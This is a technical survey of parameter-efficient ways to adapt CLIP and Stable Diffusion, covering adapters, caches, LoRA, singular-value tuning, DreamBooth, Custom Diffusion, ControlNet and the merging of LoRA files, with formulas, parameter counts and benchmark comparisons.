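Prompt tuning changes the inputs to CLIP's frozen encoders, most CLIP adapters change the outputs, and low-rank updates change the encoders' weights. A module placed after an encoder takes little compute to train, but it can only use information in the encoder's output. If CLIP's image encoder gives two kinds of cell the same embedding, no module placed after it can distinguish them, but changing the encoder's weights might give them different embeddings.

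### CLIP-Adapter's residual module

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2021), in *CLIP-Adapter*, put a small trainable network after the frozen image encoder. It shrinks the image embedding u to a quarter of its length, sets negative values to zero (the ReLU function), and expands the result to the original length:

$$A(u) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 u)$$

The classifier then compares the class names with a blend of the new embedding and the old one:

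$$u^{*} = \alpha\,A(u) + (1-\alpha)\,u$$

The residual ratio, α, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the model is plain CLIP, and at 1 the original embedding no longer reaches the classifier directly. With ViT-B/16, whose embeddings have 512 numbers, the two matrices hold 2 × 512 × 128 = 131,072 weights. Training takes fairly little compute because the gradient never has to pass through an encoder.

The best α depends on how far the images are from what CLIP already handles well. Gao and colleagues used the ResNet-50 version of CLIP with 16 images per class. On DTD, a texture dataset, accuracy rose from 40.72% at α = 0 to 66.06% at α = 0.6. On ImageNet, it rose only from 60.46% at α = 0 to 61.33% at α = 0.2, and fell to 59.05% at α = 1. With a suitable α, the blend therefore protects the adapter from overfitting.

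A similar module on the text side improved accuracy by less, and using both was no better than using the image module alone.

### Tip-Adapter's cache of labelled examples

CLIP-Adapter starts from random weights and makes 200 passes over the training images. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Tip-Adapter*, fill in a similar module without any training. Tip-Adapter runs the frozen image encoder once on each labelled image and stores the embedding with its label, in what they call a cache. A new image's embedding u is then compared with every stored embedding $u_i$, and similar stored images vote for their own class. If $y_i$ is the label of stored image i, the score of class k is

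$$z_k = s\,u\cdot v_k + \alpha \sum_{i:\,y_i=k} e^{-\beta(1-u\cdot u_i)}$$

The first term is CLIP's usual score from the class name. The second adds up the votes of the stored images. An image with the same embedding as the new one counts as 1, and less similar images count for less. α sets how much the votes matter relative to the class names and, unlike the residual ratio in CLIP-Adapter, can be larger than 1. β sets how quickly a vote shrinks as similarity falls, so with a large β only the closest stored images count.

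Suppose a picture of a lynx scores 25 for "cat" and 24 for "lynx", and the cache holds 16 images of each. If the picture's cosine similarity is 0.9 with every stored lynx and 0.8 with every stored cat, then with α = 1 and β = 5.5 the lynx votes add up to 9.2 and the cat votes to 5.3. The totals are 33.2 for lynx and 30.3 for cat, so the prediction changes from cat to lynx. With only one stored image per class, lynx would gain just 0.24 on cat, less than the initial gap of 1, and the prediction would still be cat.

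On ImageNet, again with ResNet-50 and 16 images per class, α = 1 gave the best accuracy, 62.03% compared with 60.33% for plain CLIP. At α = 4 accuracy fell to 59.14%, worse than with no cache. β mattered less, since values from 1.5 to 11.5 all gave between 61.4% and 62.03%.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues also trained the stored embeddings, starting from their original values. This version, Tip-Adapter-F, reached 65.51% after five minutes on one graphics card. CLIP-Adapter took 50 minutes to reach 63.59%, and CoOp took 14 hours and 40 minutes to reach 62.95%. An ordinary linear classifier trained on the same images scored 56.13%, about 4 points lower than CLIP scored without any training.

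However, the cache grows with the dataset. For ImageNet with 16 images per class, it holds 16,000 embeddings of 1,024 numbers each, or about 16 million values. Averaging embeddings in groups of similar size can limit this growth. Zhang, Fang and colleagues averaged the embeddings of 128 images per class into 16, and Tip-Adapter-F's accuracy still improved to 69.74%.

### An adapter inside the image encoder

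*LAS-CLIP* (Dinh-Duc, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) puts an adapter inside the image encoder to make CLIP recognise one region of a picture instead of the whole scene. The adapter takes a mask that marks the region and adds a learned number to each attention score in the encoder's last three layers, which steers attention towards the marked patches. It has between 116,000 and 145,000 parameters, and training it took 100,000 samples and two modest graphics cards. Its results were competitive with or better than those of Alpha-CLIP, an earlier model made by fine-tuning the whole image encoder on millions of samples.

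If the user supplies no mask, the adapter does nothing, so the model has the same abilities and flaws as plain CLIP. Supplying a mask adds some computation for every image, for the extra attention scores.

### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can change the inside of an encoder without adding any computation afterwards. Researchers developed it for large language models. Take a frozen matrix W with $d_1$ rows and $d_2$ columns, which turns an input x into Wx. LoRA trains two thin matrices, B with $d_1$ rows and r columns and A with r rows and $d_2$ columns, and the layer computes

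$$h = Wx + \gamma BAx$$

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor and r is the rank. At rank 1, A is a single row a and B is a single column b, so $BAx = b\,(a\cdot x)$. The update measures how far the input points in the direction a and adds that much of b to the output. At rank 2 it does this with two pairs of directions. LoRA rests on the assumption that a new task needs only a few such corrections in each matrix.

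An attention weight matrix in ViT-B/16 is 768 × 768, so it has 589,824 weights. At rank 2, B is 768 × 2 and A is 2 × 768, so LoRA trains 3,072 weights, about 0.5% as many. For a $d_1 \times d_2$ matrix at rank $r$, the share is $r(d_1+d_2)/(d_1 d_2)$, which gets smaller as the matrix gets larger.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the base model. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, the chain rule gives

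$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial B} = \gamma\,G A^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \gamma\,B^{\top} G$$

B starts at zero, so in the first step A's gradient is zero and only B changes. Both can change from the second step on. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change.

After training, a user can merge the update into the weights, because

$$Wx + \gamma BAx = (W + \gamma BA)\,x$$

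The sum $W + \gamma BA$ has the same shape as W, so a user can compute it once, store it in place of W and discard A and B. The model then runs exactly as fast as before. CLIP-Adapter's matrices can't be merged this way, because the ReLU between them means no single matrix can replace them. Users who want to swap updates, as people often do with image generators, keep A and B separate.

### CLIP-LoRA

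*Low-Rank Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Zanella and Ben Ayed, 2024) applies LoRA to CLIP with a few labelled images per class. The method, CLIP-LoRA, adds rank-2 updates to the query, key and value matrices of every attention layer in both encoders. Each encoder has 12 layers. An update has 3,072 parameters for each 768 × 768 matrix in the image encoder and 2,048 for each 512 × 512 matrix in the text encoder, so CLIP-LoRA trains 12 × 3 × (3,072 + 2,048) = 184,320 parameters in total. The loss is cross-entropy, with no penalty for moving away from the base model.

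With one labelled image per class, CLIP-LoRA averaged 72.5% accuracy over the CoOp paper's 11 datasets, compared with 67.6% for CoOp and 66.4% for MaPLe. With 16 images per class, it averaged 83.0%, which is 3 points above CoOp and 4.4 above MaPLe. PLOT++, which matches learned prompts to parts of the image, came closest at 82.1%, but it took 15.5 hours to train on ImageNet, while CLIP-LoRA took 50 minutes.

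The gains were largest where plain CLIP is weak. With 16 images per class, CLIP-LoRA scored 54.7% on aircraft types and CoOp scored 43.2%. On Food101, a dataset of dishes, CLIP-LoRA lowered the score from plain CLIP's 86.1% to 84.2%. Zanella and Ben Ayed suspect this happened because CLIP-LoRA has no penalty. CoOp, which also has none, scored 84.2% too.

CLIP-LoRA's lead over MaPLe is probably overstated. Zanella and Ben Ayed trained MaPLe with the settings from its test on new classes, and with one satellite image per class it scored 29.1% on EuroSAT, well below the 47.5% of untuned CLIP. *Singular Value Few-shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Koleilat, Rivaz and Xiao, 2025) reports averages of 81.79% for MaPLe and 82.89% for CLIP-LoRA with 16 images per class, which reduces the lead from 4.4 points to 1.1. The lead over CoOp holds up better, at 3.9 points.

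CLIP-LoRA also does reasonably well on classes it wasn't trained on. Koleilat and colleagues report 84.10% accuracy on base classes and 74.80% on new ones, and plain CLIP scores slightly lower on the new classes. CoOp trains far fewer parameters but did much worse on new classes, so a small parameter count alone doesn't prevent overfitting.

Zanella and Ben Ayed tried other placements and ranks on three of the datasets. Updating both encoders worked best on average, and updates to the value and output matrices helped most. Higher ranks sometimes lowered accuracy on ImageNet and a car dataset.

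Tuning the image encoder can also change which prompt works best. *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge* (Liu, Deng and Shao, 2026) compared "a photo of a {}" with detailed descriptions of each class, before and after applying LoRA to the image encoder. Each test had five classes, with one or five labelled images per class. On satellite images and diseased crops, the detailed descriptions led by 8 to 22 points before LoRA and by 1 to 3 points after it. On skin lesions and chest X-rays, they led only after LoRA, although the evidence for chest X-rays with one image per class was weak. The prompt with the best zero-shot accuracy may therefore not be the best one for tuning.

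### CLIP-SVD rescales the existing weights

LoRA adds a few new pairs of directions to a matrix, but every matrix is already a sum of such pairs. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds them:

$$Wx = \sum_{j} \lambda_j\, p_j\,(r_j\cdot x)$$

Each term takes the input's component along $r_j$, scales it by the singular value $\lambda_j$, and adds that multiple of $p_j$ to the output. CLIP-SVD, by Koleilat and colleagues, keeps the directions fixed and trains only the singular values. It can strengthen or weaken a matrix's response to existing directions, but it cannot add new ones. The parts can be multiplied back into an ordinary matrix, so CLIP-SVD adds no overhead at run time either.

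There is some evidence that the directions CLIP-SVD rescales correspond to concepts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) decomposes the matrices of single attention heads in CLIP's image encoder and finds directions that match textures, places, backgrounds and colours, including one for green. Rescaling could then work by strengthening the concepts that are useful for the task. This evidence applies only loosely to CLIP-SVD, because the paper decomposes the product of a head's value and output matrices, while CLIP-SVD rescales each matrix separately.

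CLIP-SVD trains the singular values of six matrices per layer in both encoders, a total of 12 × 6 × 768 + 12 × 6 × 512 = 92,160 parameters, half as many as CLIP-LoRA trains. This is about 0.06% of CLIP's roughly 150 million weights, though the paper gives 0.04%.

With one image per class, CLIP-SVD averages 73.20% accuracy on the 11 datasets, a point above CLIP-LoRA. With 16 images per class, the lead is 0.08 points, which is no real difference. The advantage is clearer on new classes, where CLIP-SVD scores 76.29%, 1.5 points above CLIP-LoRA. With 4 images per class, updating only the text encoder instead of both encoders lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and updating only the image encoder lowered it by 3.9.

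The gap is much larger on medical images. Koleilat and colleagues started from BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model pretrained on biomedical images and text, and tested ten datasets that included brain scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides. With 16 images per class, CLIP-SVD averaged 76.46% and CLIP-LoRA 70.31%. BiomedCoOp, a prompt method designed for this kind of data, scored 73.41%. However, the team tuned CLIP-SVD's learning rate on validation images separately for each dataset, and the chosen rates differ by up to a factor of 20. A laboratory with only 16 labelled images per class might not be able to repeat that search.

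### CLIP-AST picks which weights to train

Zhang, Deng and colleagues, in *Adaptive Parameter Selection for Tuning Vision-Language Models*, train some of CLIP's own weights directly. Their method, CLIP-AST, first tunes all the transformer layers for one pass over the data. It then takes the running average v of each weight's squared gradient, which the Adam optimiser has already computed. Each layer has 16 groups of parameters, such as the query weights or the query biases. CLIP-AST scores each group by the average of $1/\sqrt{v}$, trains the six groups with the highest scores and freezes the rest. It also uses PromptSRC's penalty for moving away from plain CLIP.

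The reason Zhang, Deng and colleagues give for this score, that a high-scoring group receives large updates, is not entirely convincing. Adam's step is roughly $m/\sqrt{v}$, where m is the running average of the gradient itself. A weight with small gradients has a small m as well as a small v, so a high score doesn't guarantee a large step. Their comparison of selection schemes includes training only the biases (79.96%) and choosing the same six groups for every layer (84.25%), but not choosing six at random.

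CLIP-AST still averages 85.05% with 16 images per class, about 2 points above the published averages for CLIP-LoRA and CLIP-SVD. On the test with new classes, it scores 85.94% on base classes and 76.99% on new ones, for a harmonic mean of 81.06. That is a point above PromptSRC and a point below ManiPT, the best prompt method of 2026. The paper's main comparisons leave out CLIP-LoRA, and the borrowed penalty may account for part of CLIP-AST's lead over it.

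CLIP-AST adds no parameters, so the tuned model runs as fast as plain CLIP. Training for ten passes over a dataset of cars took 100 seconds, compared with 630 for PromptSRC. But its updates can take more storage than CLIP-LoRA's, because a single 768 × 768 matrix has more than three times as many weights as the whole CLIP-LoRA update, and CLIP-AST can select several of these matrices in each layer.

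### Hyperparameters chosen with extra labels

Every method here has hyperparameters, settings that training doesn't learn, such as the learning rate, the number of steps or Tip-Adapter's α. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that works best on labelled images held back from training, but someone with only one labelled image per class needs all of them for training.

In *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Hajimiri and colleagues (2024) found that the leading few-shot methods did well only in narrowly defined experiments and with hyperparameters carefully tuned on a large set of labelled samples. Such results overstate how well the methods will work for a user who has only the advertised number of labels.

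CLIP-Adapter's accuracy can depend heavily on α. Gao and colleagues state that they searched for the best α on each dataset and reported the highest accuracy. The best value for ImageNet, 0.2, gives 54.59% on DTD instead of 66.06%. That loss of 11.5 points is more than most new methods gain over old ones. Tip-Adapter-F has the same weakness, since its α and β also come from a search on each dataset.

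Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues proposed CLAP, which they report consistently outperforms earlier methods and is much more efficient. Zanella and Ben Ayed responded by fixing CLIP-LoRA's settings in advance. It uses the same learning rate, rank and prompt ("a photo of a") on all 11 datasets, and the number of training steps is always 500 times the number of labelled images per class. When they ran Tip-Adapter-F for comparison, they limited its validation set to at most four images per class. With one training image per class, Tip-Adapter-F also had one validation image per class, and so used twice as many labels as CLIP-LoRA, but CLIP-LoRA still scored 1.6 points higher.

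Later papers followed this practice only in part. CLIP-SVD uses one learning rate for all the everyday datasets but a different one for each medical dataset. Its hand-written prompts also vary by dataset ("a centered satellite photo of", for example). Zhang, Deng and colleagues chose six groups per layer after comparing average accuracy for several group counts. Liu and colleagues fixed their settings before the analysis and used them for both kinds of prompt.

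Fixed settings address the main complaint, because a user can copy them without any extra labels. But Zanella and Ben Ayed studied ranks and placements on ImageNet, cars and satellite images, which are three of their 11 test datasets, so the defaults may suit this benchmark better than they suit a new collection of microscope images. Choosing the settings on one set of datasets and reporting accuracy on another would be a stronger test.

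### Cost and accuracy under one protocol

Koleilat and colleagues list results for most of these methods under one protocol, using ViT-B/16 and averaging over the 11 everyday datasets and three random draws of training images. The times in the table are for DTD on one A100 GPU. CLIP-AST is missing from the table because they did not include it.

With 16 images per class, CLIP-LoRA and CLIP-SVD score the same and MaPLe is about a point behind. These gaps are smaller than the differences between laboratories running the same method. For example, CLIP-Adapter scores 79.86% here and 75.5% in CLIP-LoRA's paper, possibly because the two teams set α differently. The resources they need are therefore a better basis than accuracy for choosing between the top methods. With one image per class, the choice of method affects accuracy more, since CLIP-SVD is 5 points ahead of CoOp.

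CLIP-LoRA trained faster than CoOp on ImageNet, but it is the slowest to train in this table because it takes the same number of steps on small datasets as on large ones. With 16 images per class, it takes 8,000 steps of 32 images, which is 16 passes over ImageNet's training images but about 340 passes over DTD's. CLIP-SVD is faster partly because it takes 200 steps per shot instead of 500.

Once merged, CLIP-LoRA and CLIP-SVD do the same computation, so the small difference in their run times comes from either measurement noise or an update left unmerged. Tip-Adapter appears to take more than three times as long as the others, but Zhang, Deng and colleagues measured it at only 3% slower than plain CLIP. The longer time may include building the cache.

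| Method | What is trained | Parameters | Training (minutes) | Run time (seconds) | Accuracy, 1 image per class | Accuracy, 16 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | nothing | 0 | none | not listed | 65.36 | 65.36 |
| CoOp | text prompt vectors | 2,000 | 1.84 | 7.34 | 68.09 | 79.01 |
| MaPLe | prompts in both encoders | 3.5 million | 2.95 | 7.40 | 69.27 | 81.79 |
| CLIP-Adapter | module after the image encoder | 131,100 | 4.93 | 7.48 | 67.87 | 79.86 |
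| Tip-Adapter | nothing (stored examples) | 0 | none | 24.97 | 68.89 | 76.44 |
| CLIP-LoRA | rank-2 updates in both encoders | 184,300 | 9.82 | 7.41 | 72.20 | 82.89 |
| CLIP-SVD | singular values in both encoders | 92,200 | 0.88 | 7.13 | 73.20 | 82.97 |

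## Customising Stable Diffusion from a few images

Stable Diffusion can generate a dog on a beach, but words are rarely enough to make it generate one particular dog. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022), in *An Image is Worth One Word*, asked people to describe objects in up to 30 words, in enough detail for an artist to recreate them. Images generated from these descriptions looked less like the objects, and followed the rest of the prompt less well, than images generated with a single learned word vector.

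Customisation methods learn the subject from photographs instead. For example, someone with four photos of their dog can use them to generate pictures of it in new places. The main methods differ in which parameters they train, from one vector to the entire U-Net. That choice determines the size of the resulting file and affects how much of the base model's other knowledge the adapted model keeps.

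### Textual inversion

Gal and colleagues' method, textual inversion, adds an invented word S* to the text encoder's vocabulary and learns a vector v for it. Everything else stays frozen. The objective is Stable Diffusion's usual loss with only v free to move:

$$v_* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\varepsilon,\,t}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_v(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

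Here z is the latent of one of the four photos, y is a neutral caption such as "A photo of S*", and $\tau_v$ is the text encoder with v inserted as the vector for S*. Training starts from the vector for "dog" and adjusts it so that the frozen U-Net gets better at removing noise from these photos. Afterwards the user can write "S* on the moon" in a prompt. The method is similar to CoOp for CLIP, except that the learned vector replaces the subject's name rather than the words around it.

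In Stable Diffusion version 1, the vector v has 768 numbers, or 3 kilobytes. Training is slow for a vector this small because the gradient has to pass through the U-Net and the text encoder to reach it. Gal and colleagues used three to five photos and 5,000 steps, which took about two hours on two V100 graphics cards. They used an earlier model from Rombach and colleagues, not Stable Diffusion.

A new word can only represent something the frozen network can already generate. The results often capture the general look of a subject but not its exact shape. Using two or three vectors instead of one didn't improve the likeness, and it made the images follow prompts less well. Gal and colleagues found that vectors far from those of real words capture more detail than vectors close to them, but make the rest of the prompt less effective. Changing the learning rate shifts the balance between these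 two effects.

### DreamBooth and the prior-preservation loss

*DreamBooth* (Ruiz, Li and colleagues, 2022) tunes all the layers of the U-Net on photos that are each captioned "a [V] dog", where [V] is a rare token with little meaning of its own.

The word "dog" links the subject to what the base model has learned about dogs in general, such as how they look from behind. Ruiz and colleagues measured how much this class name matters using DINO, an image encoder trained without text. They scored likeness as the average cosine similarity between the DINO embeddings of generated images and real photos. On five subjects, the score was 0.744 with the correct class name, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none.

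However, the class name also causes a problem, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. Every caption contains "dog" and every photo shows the same animal, so training changes the meaning of "dog" as well as that of [V]. Someone who then asks for "a dog" gets the dog in the photos, and the model gradually loses the ability to generate others.

The prior-preservation loss counters this by mixing ordinary dogs into the training data. Before tuning starts, the base model generates about 1,000 images from the prompt "a dog". For a network that predicts noise, the loss is then

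$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau(y)) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert \varepsilon' - \varepsilon_\theta(z'_{t'}, t', \tau(y')) \rVert^2\right]$$

The first term uses the user's photos z with the caption y = "a [V] dog". The second uses the generated images z′ with the caption y′ = "a dog", and has its own noise ε′ and time step t′. If tuning turns "a dog" into the user's dog, the second term grows. Ruiz and colleagues set λ to 1. (Their own formula predicts the clean image and also weights each time step.)

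DreamBooth tested its prior-preservation loss on 15 subjects with Imagen, a Google image generator. Without the loss, generated images of random members of the subject's class had a DINO similarity of 0.664 to the subject. With it, the similarity fell to 0.493, so the class stayed more varied. The similarity between the subject and its own generated images also fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684.

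Ruiz and colleagues needed three to five photos, about 1,000 training steps and five minutes on one A100 to customise Stable Diffusion. They also tested two subjects with different numbers of photos. The likeness score for a corgi was 0.798 with one photo, 0.876 with four and 0.864 with five. The score for a backpack was 0.494 with one photo and 0.604 with four. Corgis are common in pretraining data, which probably explains why one photo worked fairly well for the corgi.

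The drawback is storage, since every dog takes up about 3 gigabytes.

### Custom Diffusion

*Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) examines which weights change most when the whole U-Net is tuned. The cross-attention layers changed much more than the rest, although they hold only 5% of the parameters.

Custom Diffusion therefore trains only $W_K$ and $W_V$, the matrices that bring the prompt into the cross-attention layers, and the vector for a new word placed before the class name. In Stable Diffusion version 1, these matrices hold about 19 million of the U-Net's 860 million weights, and the saved file takes up 75 megabytes. Training works with as few as four photos and takes 250 steps, or six minutes on two A100s. Each step uses a batch of eight images, half of them photos of the subject, so with four photos of a dog, each appears about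 250 times, with different noise and at different sizes.

The other half of each batch is real photos, which prevent drift. Kumari and colleagues took 200 photos from LAION with captions similar to the subject's. They compared this with generating the images, as DreamBooth does. They measured drift with KID, a distance between a model's images and real photos of the same category, where lower is better. The base model scored 22.3. Custom Diffusion scored 21.0 with real photos, 34.7 with generated images and 32.6 with neither.

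By this measure, generated images didn't help. But Custom Diffusion uses a much higher learning rate than DreamBooth, and Kumari and colleagues suspect that a lower one would reduce the problem but make training take longer.

### LoRA for image generators

Kumari and colleagues also found that the change in each matrix was close to low-rank. Keeping only its strongest directions reduced the file from 75 to 15 megabytes with similar results. Forcing the change to be low-rank during training gave worse results, although LoRA, which does roughly that, became the more popular method.

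In practice, people combine LoRA with DreamBooth's captions. They freeze the U-Net's original weights and train the low-rank updates described for CLIP, usually in the U-Net's attention layers. Stable Diffusion version 1 has 16 pairs of self-attention and cross-attention layers. Rank-4 updates to the query, key, value and output matrices in all of them contain about 797,000 numbers, which take up 3.2 megabytes. The file size grows in proportion to the rank.

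LoRA also saves memory in training. Adam needs about 13 megabytes for these updates, compared with about 14 gigabytes for the full U-Net.

Training a LoRA to depict someone's dog typically takes ten or fewer photos, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026). Users can keep one small file per subject and share it through public repositories, and *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* (2026) cites this as a reason for the method's wide adoption.

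### Likeness, prompt match and overfitting

A customised model has to generate images in which the subject looks like the photos and the rest matches the prompt. The usual measure of prompt match, CLIP-T, is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and of the prompt.

The table combines two sets of scores. The first covers the 30 subjects in the DreamBooth paper. Ruiz and colleagues measured textual inversion and DreamBooth, and the LoRA scores come from *DreamBlend* (2024). The second set, from Kumari and colleagues, covers one dog with ten training photos and measures likeness with CLIP's image encoder. The training times are also theirs. The two prompt columns use different scales, so scores are comparable only within a column.

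| Method | File size | Training time | Likeness, 30 subjects | Prompt match, 30 subjects | Likeness, one dog | Prompt match, one dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 3 KB | 20 min on 2 A100s | 0.569 | 0.255 | 0.760 | 0.613 |
| DreamBooth | 3 GB | 1 hour on 4 A100s | 0.668 | 0.305 | 0.674 | 0.764 |
| Custom Diffusion | 75 MB | 6 min on 2 A100s | not listed | not listed | 0.684 | 0.764 |
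| DreamBooth with LoRA | 3.2 MB at rank 4 | not listed | 0.669 | 0.312 | not listed | not listed |

Kumari and colleagues trained DreamBooth for an hour on four A100s, which is 48 times the GPU time of the five minutes that Ruiz and colleagues report. They used another developer's code and ran 2,500 steps with batches of eight, so Custom Diffusion's speed advantage depends a lot on how long DreamBooth is trained.

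The two laboratories also disagree about likeness. Ruiz and colleagues found DreamBooth clearly ahead of textual inversion, and people also chose DreamBooth's image as the better likeness 68% of the time, compared with 22% for textual inversion. In Kumari and colleagues' test, textual inversion has the highest likeness score, but its prompt score is so low that it was probably overfitting, reproducing the training photos instead of putting the dog somewhere new. A copy of a training photo gets an excellent likeness score, so the likeness score means little without the prompt score.

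The LoRA scores come from SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion version 1, and the better base model may account for LoRA's small lead over DreamBooth. *DreamBench++* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) has the same problem, because it also used SDXL only for the LoRA version. Seven people rated images made from one reference picture per subject. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave textual inversion 0.32 for likeness, DreamBooth 0.45 and DreamBooth with LoRA 0.57.

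Other papers suggest that LoRA tends to learn the subject too weakly. *Preserve and Personalize* (2025) found that DreamBooth often produced artifacts or missed the prompt, while the LoRA version usually followed the prompt but didn't look enough like the subject. *Anchor to Expand* (2025) attributes LoRA's high scores for following the prompt to underfitting.

All of these scores are rough. In Ruiz and colleagues' study, DINO's correlation with human judgements of likeness was only 0.32, compared with 0.27 for CLIP's image encoder. Peng and colleagues found that DINO gives high scores to images with the right overall shape and colour even if details such as the face are wrong. People would notice such errors in a picture of their own dog.

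The model overfits easily because training repeats the same few photos so often. Ruiz and colleagues describe three ways DreamBooth fails. It may generate the wrong surroundings when the prompt asks for something rare. The surroundings can alter the subject, as when a backpack changes colour to suit the scene. The model may also nearly copy a training photo, especially if the prompt resembles the original setting. Long training also reduces variety, so that a dog, for example, appears in the same few poses as in the photos.

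Images of other dogs can also become less varied, even with the prior-preservation loss. For the dog in the table, Kumari and colleagues report a KID of 25.4 for the base model, 44.1 for DreamBooth and 19.5 for Custom Diffusion. Textual inversion avoids this damage because it leaves the network unchanged, so "a dog" still produces the same images as before.

### ControlNet adds a new kind of input

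None of these methods gives the user precise control over the dog's position. The angle of a head or the outline of a sitting animal is hard to describe in words. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) addresses this with ControlNet, which lets Stable Diffusion follow both a text prompt and an image, such as a sketch, a depth map or a stick figure showing a human pose.

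ControlNet freezes the U-Net and makes a trainable copy of its first half, consisting of 12 encoder blocks and the middle block. The copy starts with the pretrained weights, so it already processes images well. If a frozen block computes $F(x;\Theta)$ and the new input, after a small network has resized it, is c, the combined block computes

$$y = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

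Here $\Theta_c$ are the copy's weights. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are zero convolutions, layers that multiply the values at each grid position by a small matrix and add an offset. The matrix and offset both start at zero. In Stable Diffusion, the copy's outputs feed into the U-Net's middle block and second half.

At the start of training, $Z_2$ outputs zero, so the combined model generates exactly what the base model would. $Z_2$ can still be trained from zero, like LoRA's matrix B. It changes in the first step, and the copy and $Z_1$ start to change in the second.

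The zeros protect the copy from random noise during training. When Zhang and colleagues started these layers with random values instead, performance fell to about the level of a much smaller version with no pretrained copy.

With the zero convolutions, the model generates good images throughout training, but the new input has no visible effect on them at first. The model then suddenly starts following the input, usually within 10,000 steps (at step 6,133 in one example). Training uses about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than tuning Stable Diffusion without the copy.

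ControlNet needs many more than four images, because it has to learn a general rule for following sketches or poses. Zhang and colleagues got recognisable results from 1,000 training images and better ones from more. For depth maps, they trained ControlNet on 200,000 images for five days on one consumer graphics card. Stability AI had trained its own depth model on over 12 million images, using thousands of processor hours. Twelve people tried to tell the two models' images apart and were right 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

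The control isn't exact. In another test, Zhang and colleagues supplied maps that marked regions such as sky and building, then used a separate model to find the same regions in the generated images. The overlap with the original maps was 0.35, compared with 0.58 for real photographs. The score of 0.35 was still the best among the methods they tested.

Each kind of input needs its own trained ControlNet (*OmniControlNet*, 2024), but a user can download one that someone else has trained. Zhang and colleagues showed that a ControlNet trained on the original Stable Diffusion also works on versions that other people have tuned, and that adding the outputs of two ControlNets lets a user supply a pose and a depth map together. The dog's owner could therefore load a LoRA for the dog's appearance and a ControlNet for its outline. A sketch or depth map would work better for the dog than a pose figure,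 since the pose ControlNet was trained on human poses.

### Combining several LoRA files

Because LoRA updates are just additions to the weights, the simplest way to combine them is to add them all:

$$W = W_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i\, \Delta W_i$$

Each $\alpha_i$ sets the strength of one LoRA. Combining LoRAs this way often works for one subject and one style, but results get worse when the updates overlap or conflict, as *LoRA-Key* (2026) notes.

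One common measure of this interference is $\lVert \Delta W_i^{\top} \Delta W_j \rVert_F$, the size of the product of two updates. It is zero when the two updates change a layer's output in perpendicular directions. Even then, their effects can interact when the updates are added together, because each layer's output passes through many more layers.

The way people train LoRA files makes this worse. All the photos for a dog's LoRA show the dog, so the loss doesn't penalise the LoRA for also altering a cat. Xia (2026), in *MORE*, measured the effect on FLUX.1-dev, a transformer-based generator, with one LoRA for each of 20 subjects. As is common practice, they all used the same rare token, "sks". With ten LoRA files loaded, the nine wrong ones together typically contributed about eight times as much output energy as the right one. With 20 loaded, the 19 wrong ones contributed 17 times as much.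 These ratios are roughly what you would expect if each wrong LoRA responded almost as strongly as the right one.

Loading only the two LoRA files that the prompt needed didn't solve the problem. Xia asked for pairs such as "a sks cat and a sks robot toy in a grassy field" and counted how many images contained both subjects without forming a split-screen collage. With the two LoRA files added at full strength, 1.7% of 120 images met this standard. With FLUX.1-dev alone, prompted with ordinary class names, 26.7% did. In the failures, one subject disappeared, the two merged into a hybrid, or the image split into panels.

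The base model's low score means that part of the failure is inherited. Kumari and colleagues saw the same thing with Stable Diffusion. Custom Diffusion couldn't put a customised dog and cat in one scene, and the base model also struggled with an ordinary dog and cat. In both models, the regions that attended to "dog" largely overlapped with those that attended to "cat".

Several methods try to reduce the interference. Custom Diffusion merges its tuned matrices by solving a small optimisation problem:

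$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \lVert W C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} - W_0 C_{\text{reg}}^{\top} \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad W C^{\top} = V$$

C holds the encoded words from all the subjects' captions, and V holds the outputs that each subject's tuned matrix gives for them. The merged matrix must reproduce these outputs exactly while keeping its outputs on about 1,000 ordinary captions, $C_{\text{reg}}$, as unchanged as possible. Computing it takes about two seconds.

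Other methods avoid merging the LoRAs. *LILAC* (2026) generates subjects in separate passes with one LoRA active in each. For a subject and a style, *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) picks one of the two LoRAs at each layer, whichever changes that layer's output more. Running each LoRA separately and averaging the noise predictions also avoids merging, but in Xia's test this kept both subjects in only 10.8% of images.

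Xia's own method first fits a single compact update that imitates each LoRA on that LoRA's prompts. The user then assigns each subject to a region of the image. For the first 8 of 28 denoising steps, when the layout forms, each region receives only its own subject's part of the update. The method also strengthens attention between each region and the words for its subject throughout generation. In a few early steps, it pushes the prediction away from one in which the regions are swapped. Both subjects appeared in 94.2% of images with ten LoRA files merged, and in 78.3% with 20. The best competing method, *FreeFuse* (2025), reached 50.8% and 35.8%, but it finds the regions automatically. Xia's method reached 70.0% and 55.0% when it also found them automatically.

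Much of this gain comes from strengthening attention rather than from the LoRA files. Strengthening attention in FLUX.1-dev without any LoRA raised its score from 26.7% to 78.3%, although the objects were generic. The exact figures may not apply to other collections of LoRA files, because Xia's all share one rare token, and giving each subject its own token might reduce the interference. The score also measures only whether an object of each class is present, so a picture with the wrong cat can pass. Xia was the only person who judged the images by eye.

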